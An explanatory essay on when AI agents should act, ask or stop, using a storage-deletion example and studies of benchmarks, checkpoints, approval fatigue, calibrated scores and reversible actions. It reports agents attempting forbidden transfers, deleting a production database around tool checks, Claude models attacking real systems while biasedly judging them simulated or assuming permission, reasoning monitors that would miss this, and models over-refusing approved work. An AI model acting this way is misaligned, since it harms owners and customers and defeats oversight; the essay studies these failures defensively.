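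The models were also no more careful when a task would change something. They declined in 63% of the tasks that involved a change and 62% of those that only asked for information. Three models tried to transfer $5 million in a task where they should have stopped, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

A language model generated the tasks, but three people each reviewed 100 pairs and judged at least 94% of them well designed, so faulty tasks explain little of the shortfall. The test predates the newest models, so its scores are less informative about them.

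### Uncertainty that doesn't matter

GPT-6 Astra, one of those newer models, had the opposite problem on another benchmark. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, gave it 4,320 puzzles about choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching people. In each one, the model had to pick the right next step:

- **Act** if some action is acceptable whatever the missing information turns out to be.
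- **Ask** if every possibility has an acceptable action, but no single action is acceptable in all of them.
- **Relax a constraint** if nothing satisfies the request as it stands.

Suppose the storage agent must free 100 GB and doesn't know whether the company cares more about cost or speed. If deleting the same volume is best either way, the agent doesn't need to ask. If the best volume to delete depends on the priority, it should ask which matters more. If no deletable volume is large enough, knowing the company's priorities won't help, and the agent should propose a smaller target. An agent that asks whenever something is unknown gets only the second case right.

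GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the puzzles correctly, and got both members of a pair right 85.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were in puzzles where it should have acted. It failed to act in 14% of those puzzles, but failed to ask or relax a constraint correctly in less than 1% of the others. Claude Sonnet 5 also tended to err by not acting when it should have.

Results on the two benchmarks probably differ because Li and colleagues' puzzles state all the relevant facts and offer asking as a possible answer. In *AgentAbstain*, the agent had to find the problem while doing other work. So GPT-6 Astra's good score doesn't mean it would notice a conflicting record during a real clean-up.

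Li and colleagues changed the instructions for half of the puzzles, specifying the form of the answer and asking for supporting evidence, such as the actions that would be acceptable under each possible preference. This raised GPT-6 Astra's score on pairs from 85.7% to 95.2%. A company could similarly require its agent to state, before asking a question, what it would do after each possible answer, since the question is unnecessary if every answer leads to the same action.

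### A checkpoint outside the model

A developer can also put the decision to stop in ordinary software that runs before each command. *Designing for Doubt* tests a checkpoint with three parts:

1. The software checks that the command includes every required detail, such as which volume to delete.
2. It tries to confirm the facts that the command depends on.
3. A separate language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user has explicitly approved this action.

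None of these checks uses the agent's confidence. An agent that is 99.9% sure about a volume still can't delete it without approval, and a blocked command leads to a specific question, another check or a handover to a person.

The test used 120 hazardous scenarios, in which the agent should have paused, and 24 safe ones, in which the user had supplied everything needed. The table shows results for three of the seven models.

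| Model | Safeguard | Hazardous scenarios stopped | Safe scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | Instruction to be careful | 83% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | Checkpoint | 90% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 62% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Instruction to be careful | 76% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Checkpoint | 90% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 51% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction to be careful | 63% | 83% |
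| Llama 3.1 8B | Checkpoint | 88% | 75% |

Telling GPT-4o to be careful made it refuse nearly everything, including actions the user had clearly approved. The same instruction improved GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models on both measures, so a developer can't predict its effect without testing it. All seven models stopped hazardous actions most often with the checkpoint, at rates between 87.5% and 91%. *Designing for Doubt* suggests that in the remaining cases the agent declined without calling a tool, so the checkpoint never ran.

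These results are preliminary. GPT-4o's 92% represents 22 successes in only 24 safe scenarios, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 99%. The researchers built the hazardous scenarios around the same three kinds of gap that the checkpoint looks for, so the checkpoint may do worse on problems nobody anticipated. If the company's records wrongly list a volume as unused and an engineer approves its deletion, all three checks will pass.

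A checkpoint can also stop only the actions that pass through it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database sent its command straight to the cloud provider, so a checkpoint attached only to an official "delete volume" tool would not have stopped it.

### Mistaking a real system for a test

An agent may see no reason to ask because it has concluded that its actions have no real effects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

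Anthropic first said, in July, that the attacks happened because the models believed the targets were part of the exercise. After a closer investigation, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards explanations that let them continue. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence against this. When researchers showed the same pieces of evidence one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. In replays of the incident, making the evidence clearer hardly changed the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

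Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the exercise allowed the attack. An agent can therefore be right about the effects of an action and still be wrong about whether it has permission.

Being fairly sure that a system is a simulation isn't enough to justify acting when mistakes are costly. Suppose an agent knows that a storage volume is in use but is 99% sure that the volume belongs to a simulation. If deleting a live volume would cost $100,000, the expected loss from deleting this one is still $1,000. And if the agent's reasoning is biased towards conclusions that let it finish the task, the 99% estimate is unreliable.

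In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took seriously harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Because the replication really was a simulation, it is hard to know how the newer models would behave on a live system. Anthropic also found that monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the original incident, because they would have relied on its reasoning that nothing was real. A company should therefore determine which systems are live from its own configuration, not from the agent.

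### The cost of asking too often

In *AgentAbstain*, half of the tasks contained a reason to stop. In ordinary work the share is probably much smaller. Suppose it is one in 100, and that whenever a model fails to act on a task with no reason to stop, it interrupts an engineer. Over 1,000 tasks, Opus 4.7 would interrupt about 241 times, about eight of them with good reason, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 101 times, six or seven of them with good reason. If an interruption costs $5 and a missed problem costs $100,000, Opus 4.7's extra interruptions are well worth it, provided the engineer still reads each request carefully.

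People often don't review a system's requests for approval carefully. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that constant requests also prevent users from starting a long task and walking away.

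Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Careful users would also approve 97% if 97% were safe, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, in which people caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with this classifier, so an independent test would be more convincing.

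If these rates applied to the storage company, routine approval would be worth very little. At 99.9% confidence, a deletion has an expected loss of $100. An engineer who catches 17% of the bad deletions, and never blocks a good one, saves $17 per request on average. One who catches 5% saves $5, which barely covers the cost of the interruption. Each unnecessary request can therefore make later ones less useful, and an agent that considers each request separately overlooks this effect.

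It also undermines the theorems about asking for help, which assume that the mentor's answers are as good after thousands of requests as they were at the start. The mentor's task in those theorems is harder than clicking "approve", because they must say what they would do themselves.

The way an agent asks may matter as much as how often. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests. Plans also contain more to disagree with, so the rates for plans and individual requests aren't directly comparable. Still, the storage agent could ask an engineer "Which team owns this volume, and when did they last need it?" instead of "May I delete it?" The engineer can't answer that out of habit, and the reply may contain something the agent didn't know.

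## What does a decision-maker need besides the estimate?

Even when the storage agent phrases its question well, an engineer needs more than the agent's 99.9% estimate to answer it. The engineer also needs to know what harm a mistake would cause and to whom, what else the company could do, how earlier outputs with the same score turned out, what the agent didn't look at, and how to undo the deletion.

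### What the estimate leaves out

A company that ignores other people's losses can make a bad decision even with an accurate score. Suppose that deleting live data costs the company $10,000 and its customers $90,000. If the company counts only its own loss, its threshold for deleting data falls from 99.9% to 99.0%. At a score of 99.5%, it expects to gain about $50 per deletion, while its customers lose $450 on average.

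An engineer who compares only deleting with keeping will also overlook better options, such as a $5 inspection.

Without a record of past deletions, the engineer can't tell whether the agent is right 99.9% of the time or 98%, and at 98% each deletion loses $1,902 on average. The record should cover the same version of the agent and the same kind of volume. It should also go back far enough for mistakes to have been discovered, since nobody may notice that a disaster archive is missing until they need it. If half of all mistakes are discovered only after a year, a record of this year's deletions will show at most about half of the mistakes.

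The engineer may also know something the agent doesn't. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) discusses a doctor who uses a model to help diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a calibrated 10% probability of melanoma, and one in ten of them tells the doctor that the mole has changed recently. If 55% of those patients have melanoma and 5% of the others do, the average is still 10%, but the doctor shouldn't use 10% for any of them.

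Hullman and colleagues point out that a fact known to the person but not to the model matters most when it settles the question and the model's own data are uninformative. If the person knows nothing extra, Hullman and colleagues expect the best decisions to come from following the model, because studies have tended to find that statistical predictions beat human judgement based on the same information. A company that asks an engineer to review deletions should therefore make sure the engineer can see more than the agent did.

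Finally, if the company has no way to limit the damage, any error in these other items can cost the full $100,000.

### Checking the output itself

Sometimes the engineer can check an output directly and hardly needs the estimate. A confidence score is evidence about the source of an answer, but a good check tests the answer itself and would give a different result if the answer were wrong.

The clearest case is a machine-checked proof. In the study of 87 open conjectures, every solution came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program verifies that each step follows from the ones before. The model's scores were inflated, but once Lean has accepted a proof, it doesn't matter whether the model's estimated chance of finding one was 50% or 85%.

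Ordinary tests let through more wrong answers than a proof checker, which accepts almost none. Suppose 35% of a coding agent's patches are right, the rate that Kaddour and colleagues measured for one model. If the tests accept every right patch and 10% of the wrong ones, 84% of the accepted patches are right. For 99.9% of accepted patches to be right, the tests could accept only about one in 1,900 wrong patches.

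Lean confirms only the formal statement, though, which may differ from the one people meant. Khaitan and colleagues report that two of the model's answers relied on the researchers having left conditions out of their wording. In one, the wording allowed a number to be zero, in which case an equation in the problem imposed no real constraint. Both answers were correct for the problem as written, but the researchers didn't count them.

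Lean's library also lacks some of the geometry these conjectures involve, so a few proofs take geometric facts as assumptions. To catch bad translations, Khaitan and colleagues had one model turn each formal statement back into English and another compare the result with the original. This exposed a draft that had left out a change of scale, an omission that would have made one of its assumptions meaningless. But the comparing model can also be wrong, so some uncertainty remains about whether the proof answers the intended question.

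The storage company has the same problem with a script that checks whether any running service is connected to a volume. Even if the script is completely reliable, it doesn't establish whether anyone will need the files, which is what the company wants to know. An archive kept for disaster recovery, for example, has no services connected to it until a disaster happens.

### Why a second opinion may add little

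If no such check exists, the engineer can ask other models or get evidence from another source, such as the volume's owner. Either helps only to the extent that it catches mistakes the first model missed.

Suppose one in 1,000 quiet volumes is in use, and each model approves every unused volume but also wrongly approves 10% of the in-use ones. The table compares four ways to check. In the third row, every model wrongly approves the same 8% of in-use volumes, perhaps because they have no traffic, and the models' other errors are independent.

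| Who approves the deletion | In-use volumes approved | Approved volumes that are in use |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three models with independent errors | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three models with mostly shared errors | 8% | 1 in 12,500 |
| One model and an owner who independently misses 5% | 0.5% | 1 in 200,000 |

Three models with mostly shared errors don't meet the one-in-20,000 standard for skipping a $5 inspection, and adding more such models wouldn't help because the shared 8% would remain. Asking the owner meets the standard because the owner's mistakes have different causes.

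Language models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote can't identify which model that is. Someone who looked up the law could find the right answer, so here too a direct check would add more than another model's answer.

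Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, the squared error of their average is, compared with that of one forecaster,

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

The three models' errors have a correlation of 0.85, so together the models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. An unlimited number of models with that correlation would be worth only 1.3, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. These models are no longer current, but better ones may not differ more from one another, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

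### What people do with a score

A good estimate is useful only if it leads to better decisions, and experiments on whether it does have had mixed results. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and 175 others decided whether to approve loans. Calibrating the model cut its calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But people's decisions followed the calibrated scores about as closely as the uncalibrated ones, and they trusted both about equally.

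Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the scores using Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *prospect theory*, which holds that people underrate high probabilities. If people react to a stated 90% as though it were 80%, the display shows 90% when the true figure is 80%. With this correction, decisions followed the scores more closely in both tasks.

But the correction would be dangerous when confidence is close to 100%. With the researchers' settings, people react to a stated 99.9% as though it were about 99%, so the display would have to state about 99.996% for them to react as they should to 99.9%. An engineer who used that number in the threshold formula would understate the risk of a mistake by a factor of about 27. The study also measured agreement with the scores, which isn't the same as making better decisions.

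*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports that showing people the model's uncertainty helped slightly. The 445 participants judged cases such as whether a student would pass a class. Those who saw the AI's prediction did much better than those without help, and those who also saw its uncertainty did a little better still (p = 0.049). In a second experiment with 600 people, showing a distribution instead of a single figure made no measurable difference.

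Marusich and colleagues used the known answers to make sure that their uncertainty estimates were good, which nobody can do for a new case. Even with these estimates, only 7 of the 148 people who saw them in the first experiment were more accurate than the AI advising them. The people had the same information as the AI, so they had little to add.

Misleading confidence labels can cancel the benefit of advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. After answering each one, people saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right advice was labelled high confidence or wrong advice low, but by only two points when these labels were reversed. Wrong advice labelled high confidence made people less accurate than they had been alone.

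Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of label calibrated, but it is much more informative than a calibrated score, because the AI's confidence was high when its answer was right and low when it was wrong. No real system can do this for every answer unless it can already identify the wrong ones. The experiment is better evidence of the harm from a confident mistake than of what calibrated scores can achieve.

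An AI's confidence can also change how confident people are in their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence, which made most of them worse at judging their own accuracy. An engineer should therefore write down their own opinion of a volume before seeing the agent's score.

### Scores that fit the person's own judgement

Even a rational person may be unable to make the best use of a calibrated score. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves this for people who have their own opinion about each case and trust a prediction more when its score is higher. The table shows how this could happen with 200 volumes.

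| Agent's score | Engineer's own view | Volumes | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | doubtful | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| 0.7 | confident | 40 | 34 (85%) |
| 0.9 | doubtful | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| 0.9 | confident | 90 | 86 (96%) |

The agent is calibrated, since 70 of the 100 volumes it scores at 0.7 are unused, as are 90 of the 100 it scores at 0.9. The engineer's view is informative too. But among the volumes the engineer doubts, those scored 0.9 are less likely to be unused than those scored 0.7. This could happen if the agent gives 0.9 to volumes with no traffic at all, and the engineer doubts only those whose names suggest an archive.

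If a correct deletion gains as much as a wrong one loses, the best policy is to delete every volume except the ten in the third row. A doubtful engineer following this policy would have to delete at a score of 0.7 and refuse at 0.9. Nobody who trusts higher scores more would do that.

The problem can be fixed by calibrating the agent's scores separately for each level of the engineer's confidence. This is multicalibration, with the engineer's confidence levels as the groups. The four scores become 0.60, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.96, and the engineer can follow them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that this is enough to make the scores *aligned*, meaning that a higher score, or more confidence from the person, never goes with a lower chance of being right.

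*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested alignment in a card game with 703 people. Each participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, saw a calibrated AI's probability that it was red, and could then change the guess. The game varied alignment by choosing which cards to show. In the worst-aligned group, it tilted the visible cards towards the AI's probability.

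When people's first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of the scores, because the groups also saw different cards. In the worst-aligned group, the cards tended to mislead people in the same direction as the AI, so the AI seldom corrected their guesses.

A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because it saw the same kind of cards as the worst-aligned group, but with AI scores that the researchers had recalibrated using other participants' confidence. Recalibration improved final guesses by about two points, though the evidence was strong only for people whose first guess was already the best one.

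*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that alignment can also help people learn the best decision rule from experience more efficiently. For irreversible actions, though, the company should gather that experience on cases where a mistake would do little harm.

### Prediction sets in people's hands

A prediction set doesn't show which of its members is most likely, so people can use the same set in different ways. Hullman and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, A, B and C, whose prior probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% set that contains B and C. Someone who keeps the prior odds within the set gives B a probability of 63%, while someone who treats the members as equally likely gives it 50%. A cautious person may ignore the probabilities and plan for whichever of B and C is worse.

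Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from such sets anyway. In their main experiment, 450 people labelled images, emotions in online comments, or names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw conformal sets that contained the correct answer about as often as the top three did.

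People who saw conformal sets were the most accurate in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they scored 59.1%, compared with 55.4% for those who saw the top three answers. The conformal sets were also smaller, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and helped most when they contained only one. They didn't consistently save time.

The model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time for emotions, so people would have done better by accepting it. In the image task, the model's help tended to make people worse at identifying the kinds of object it recognised badly, such as batteries and buckets, so relying on a set can make someone less accurate where the model is weak.

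Requiring people to choose from a prediction set can raise their accuracy further. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who labelled images. People who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could also give another answer, which suggests that people often answered outside the set when they should have trusted it.

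The drawback is that when the set omits the right answer, even someone who knows that answer has to choose a wrong one. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) describes a way to limit how often this happens, and reports that reducing this harm lowers average accuracy. A forced choice would be a mistake for the storage volume, because if the set contained only "unused", an engineer who recognised a disaster archive could not stop the deletion.

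These experiments mostly count right answers, and Hullman and colleagues object that this treats all errors as equally bad. They also note that the differences between displays are usually small, at most a few percentage points. A company that needs an error rate below one in 1,000 can't expect to get it by changing how it displays the score.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft engineers have long needed failure rates far lower than that. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing can't establish rates that low. By the rule of three, bounding a failure rate at one per billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

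Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A program that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has only about an even chance of surviving another thousand, if we know almost nothing else about it. Likewise, if the storage company starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, then after 3,000 clean deletions there is only about an even chance that the next 3,000 will be clean.

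One response is to add a redundant safeguard. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But if just 1% of one safeguard's failures also disable the other, both fail together about once in 100,000. To show that the share is no higher than 1%, the company would need about 300 failures of the first safeguard, and therefore about 300,000 trials. It is also hard to make safeguards fail independently. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written separately, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

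Engineers can also act in stages to find a hidden fault early. If 10% of an agent's deletions are wrong, a first batch of 50 destroys about five live volumes, and their owners may complain before the agent deletes hundreds more.

Proof can also help if engineers apply it to a short program. An engineer might prove that the program that carries out deletions refuses to delete any volume without a verified copy, even though nobody can prove that an agent will never misjudge a volume. The company then relies on that program and its own backups, and much less on the agent's judgement.

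### Making the deletion reversible

Having a copy of the volume improves the decision more than a much better score would. In the table, the agent is right either 99.9% of the time, as it reports, or only 98%. Making a copy costs $5, and restoring the volume from it costs $200. The inspection also costs $5 and is right 99% of the time.

| Option | Agent right 99.9% of the time | Agent right 98% of the time |
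|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | −$0.10 | −$1,902 |
| Delete at once, with a tenth as many errors | $89.99 | −$100 |
| Inspect, then delete if the volume looks unused | $92.90 | $72 |
| Copy, then delete | $94.70 | $89 |
| Copy, then delete, if 1 in 100 copies can't be restored | $93.70 | $69 |

Making a $5 copy before deleting helps the company more than even cutting the agent's errors to a tenth would. Deleting without a copy would be as good only if the agent made a mistake no more than about once in 19,000 deletions, and the company would need about 57,000 deletions without a mistake to confirm that rate. With a copy, the company also depends much less on knowing how reliable the agent is. If the agent turns out to be right only 98% of the time, the average cost of deleting at once rises by about $1,900, while the average cost of copying first rises by less than $6.

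The copy has to survive whatever destroys the original. PocketOS had backups, but they were on the volume that its agent deleted. The company should keep the copy where the agent can't reach it, practise restoring it, and keep it long enough for people to notice most mistakes.

Some actions can't be undone by restoring a copy. A company can't take back an email once someone has read it, but it can hold the email for ten minutes before sending it. If a delay is also impossible, the decision depends much more on the estimated probability.

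### A decision record for the storage volume

An engineer can put all this in a short record before approving the deletion. The record below uses invented figures and calculates the value of each option from the agent's estimate of 99.9%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Delete one storage volume with no recent traffic and no backup |
| Agent's estimate | 99.9% that the volume is unused |
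| Gain if the volume is unused | $100, to the company |
| Loss if it is in use | $10,000 to the company and $90,000 to its customers |
| Action threshold | 99.9001%, just above the agent's score |
| Record of the score | 1,200 deletions by this version of the agent at this score, all at least a year old, with no known mistakes; error rate at most 0.25%, with 95% confidence |
| Facts the agent didn't see | The owner is a test team, which last used the volume in March and doesn't need it |
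| Direct check | No running service is connected to the volume; this doesn't rule out a later need |
| Alternatives | Keep the volume: $0. Delete at once: −$0.10. Inspect first: $92.90. Copy first: $94.70 |
| Limit on the damage | A copy in an account the agent can't reach, kept for a year; an engineer has restored it once as a test |
| Decision | Copy the volume, then delete it |
| If the error rate is really 0.25% | The decision is still worth $94.25 |
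| Reason to stop | The copy fails its test, or another team claims the files |
| Responsible | A named engineer, who checks for complaints before the copy expires |

The agent's estimate has little influence on this decision. At a score of 90%, copying and then deleting would still be worth $65, so the engineer would still do it. The result of the test restore matters more, because if the copy were useless and the company had no other safeguard, deleting would lose ten cents on average and could cost $100,000.
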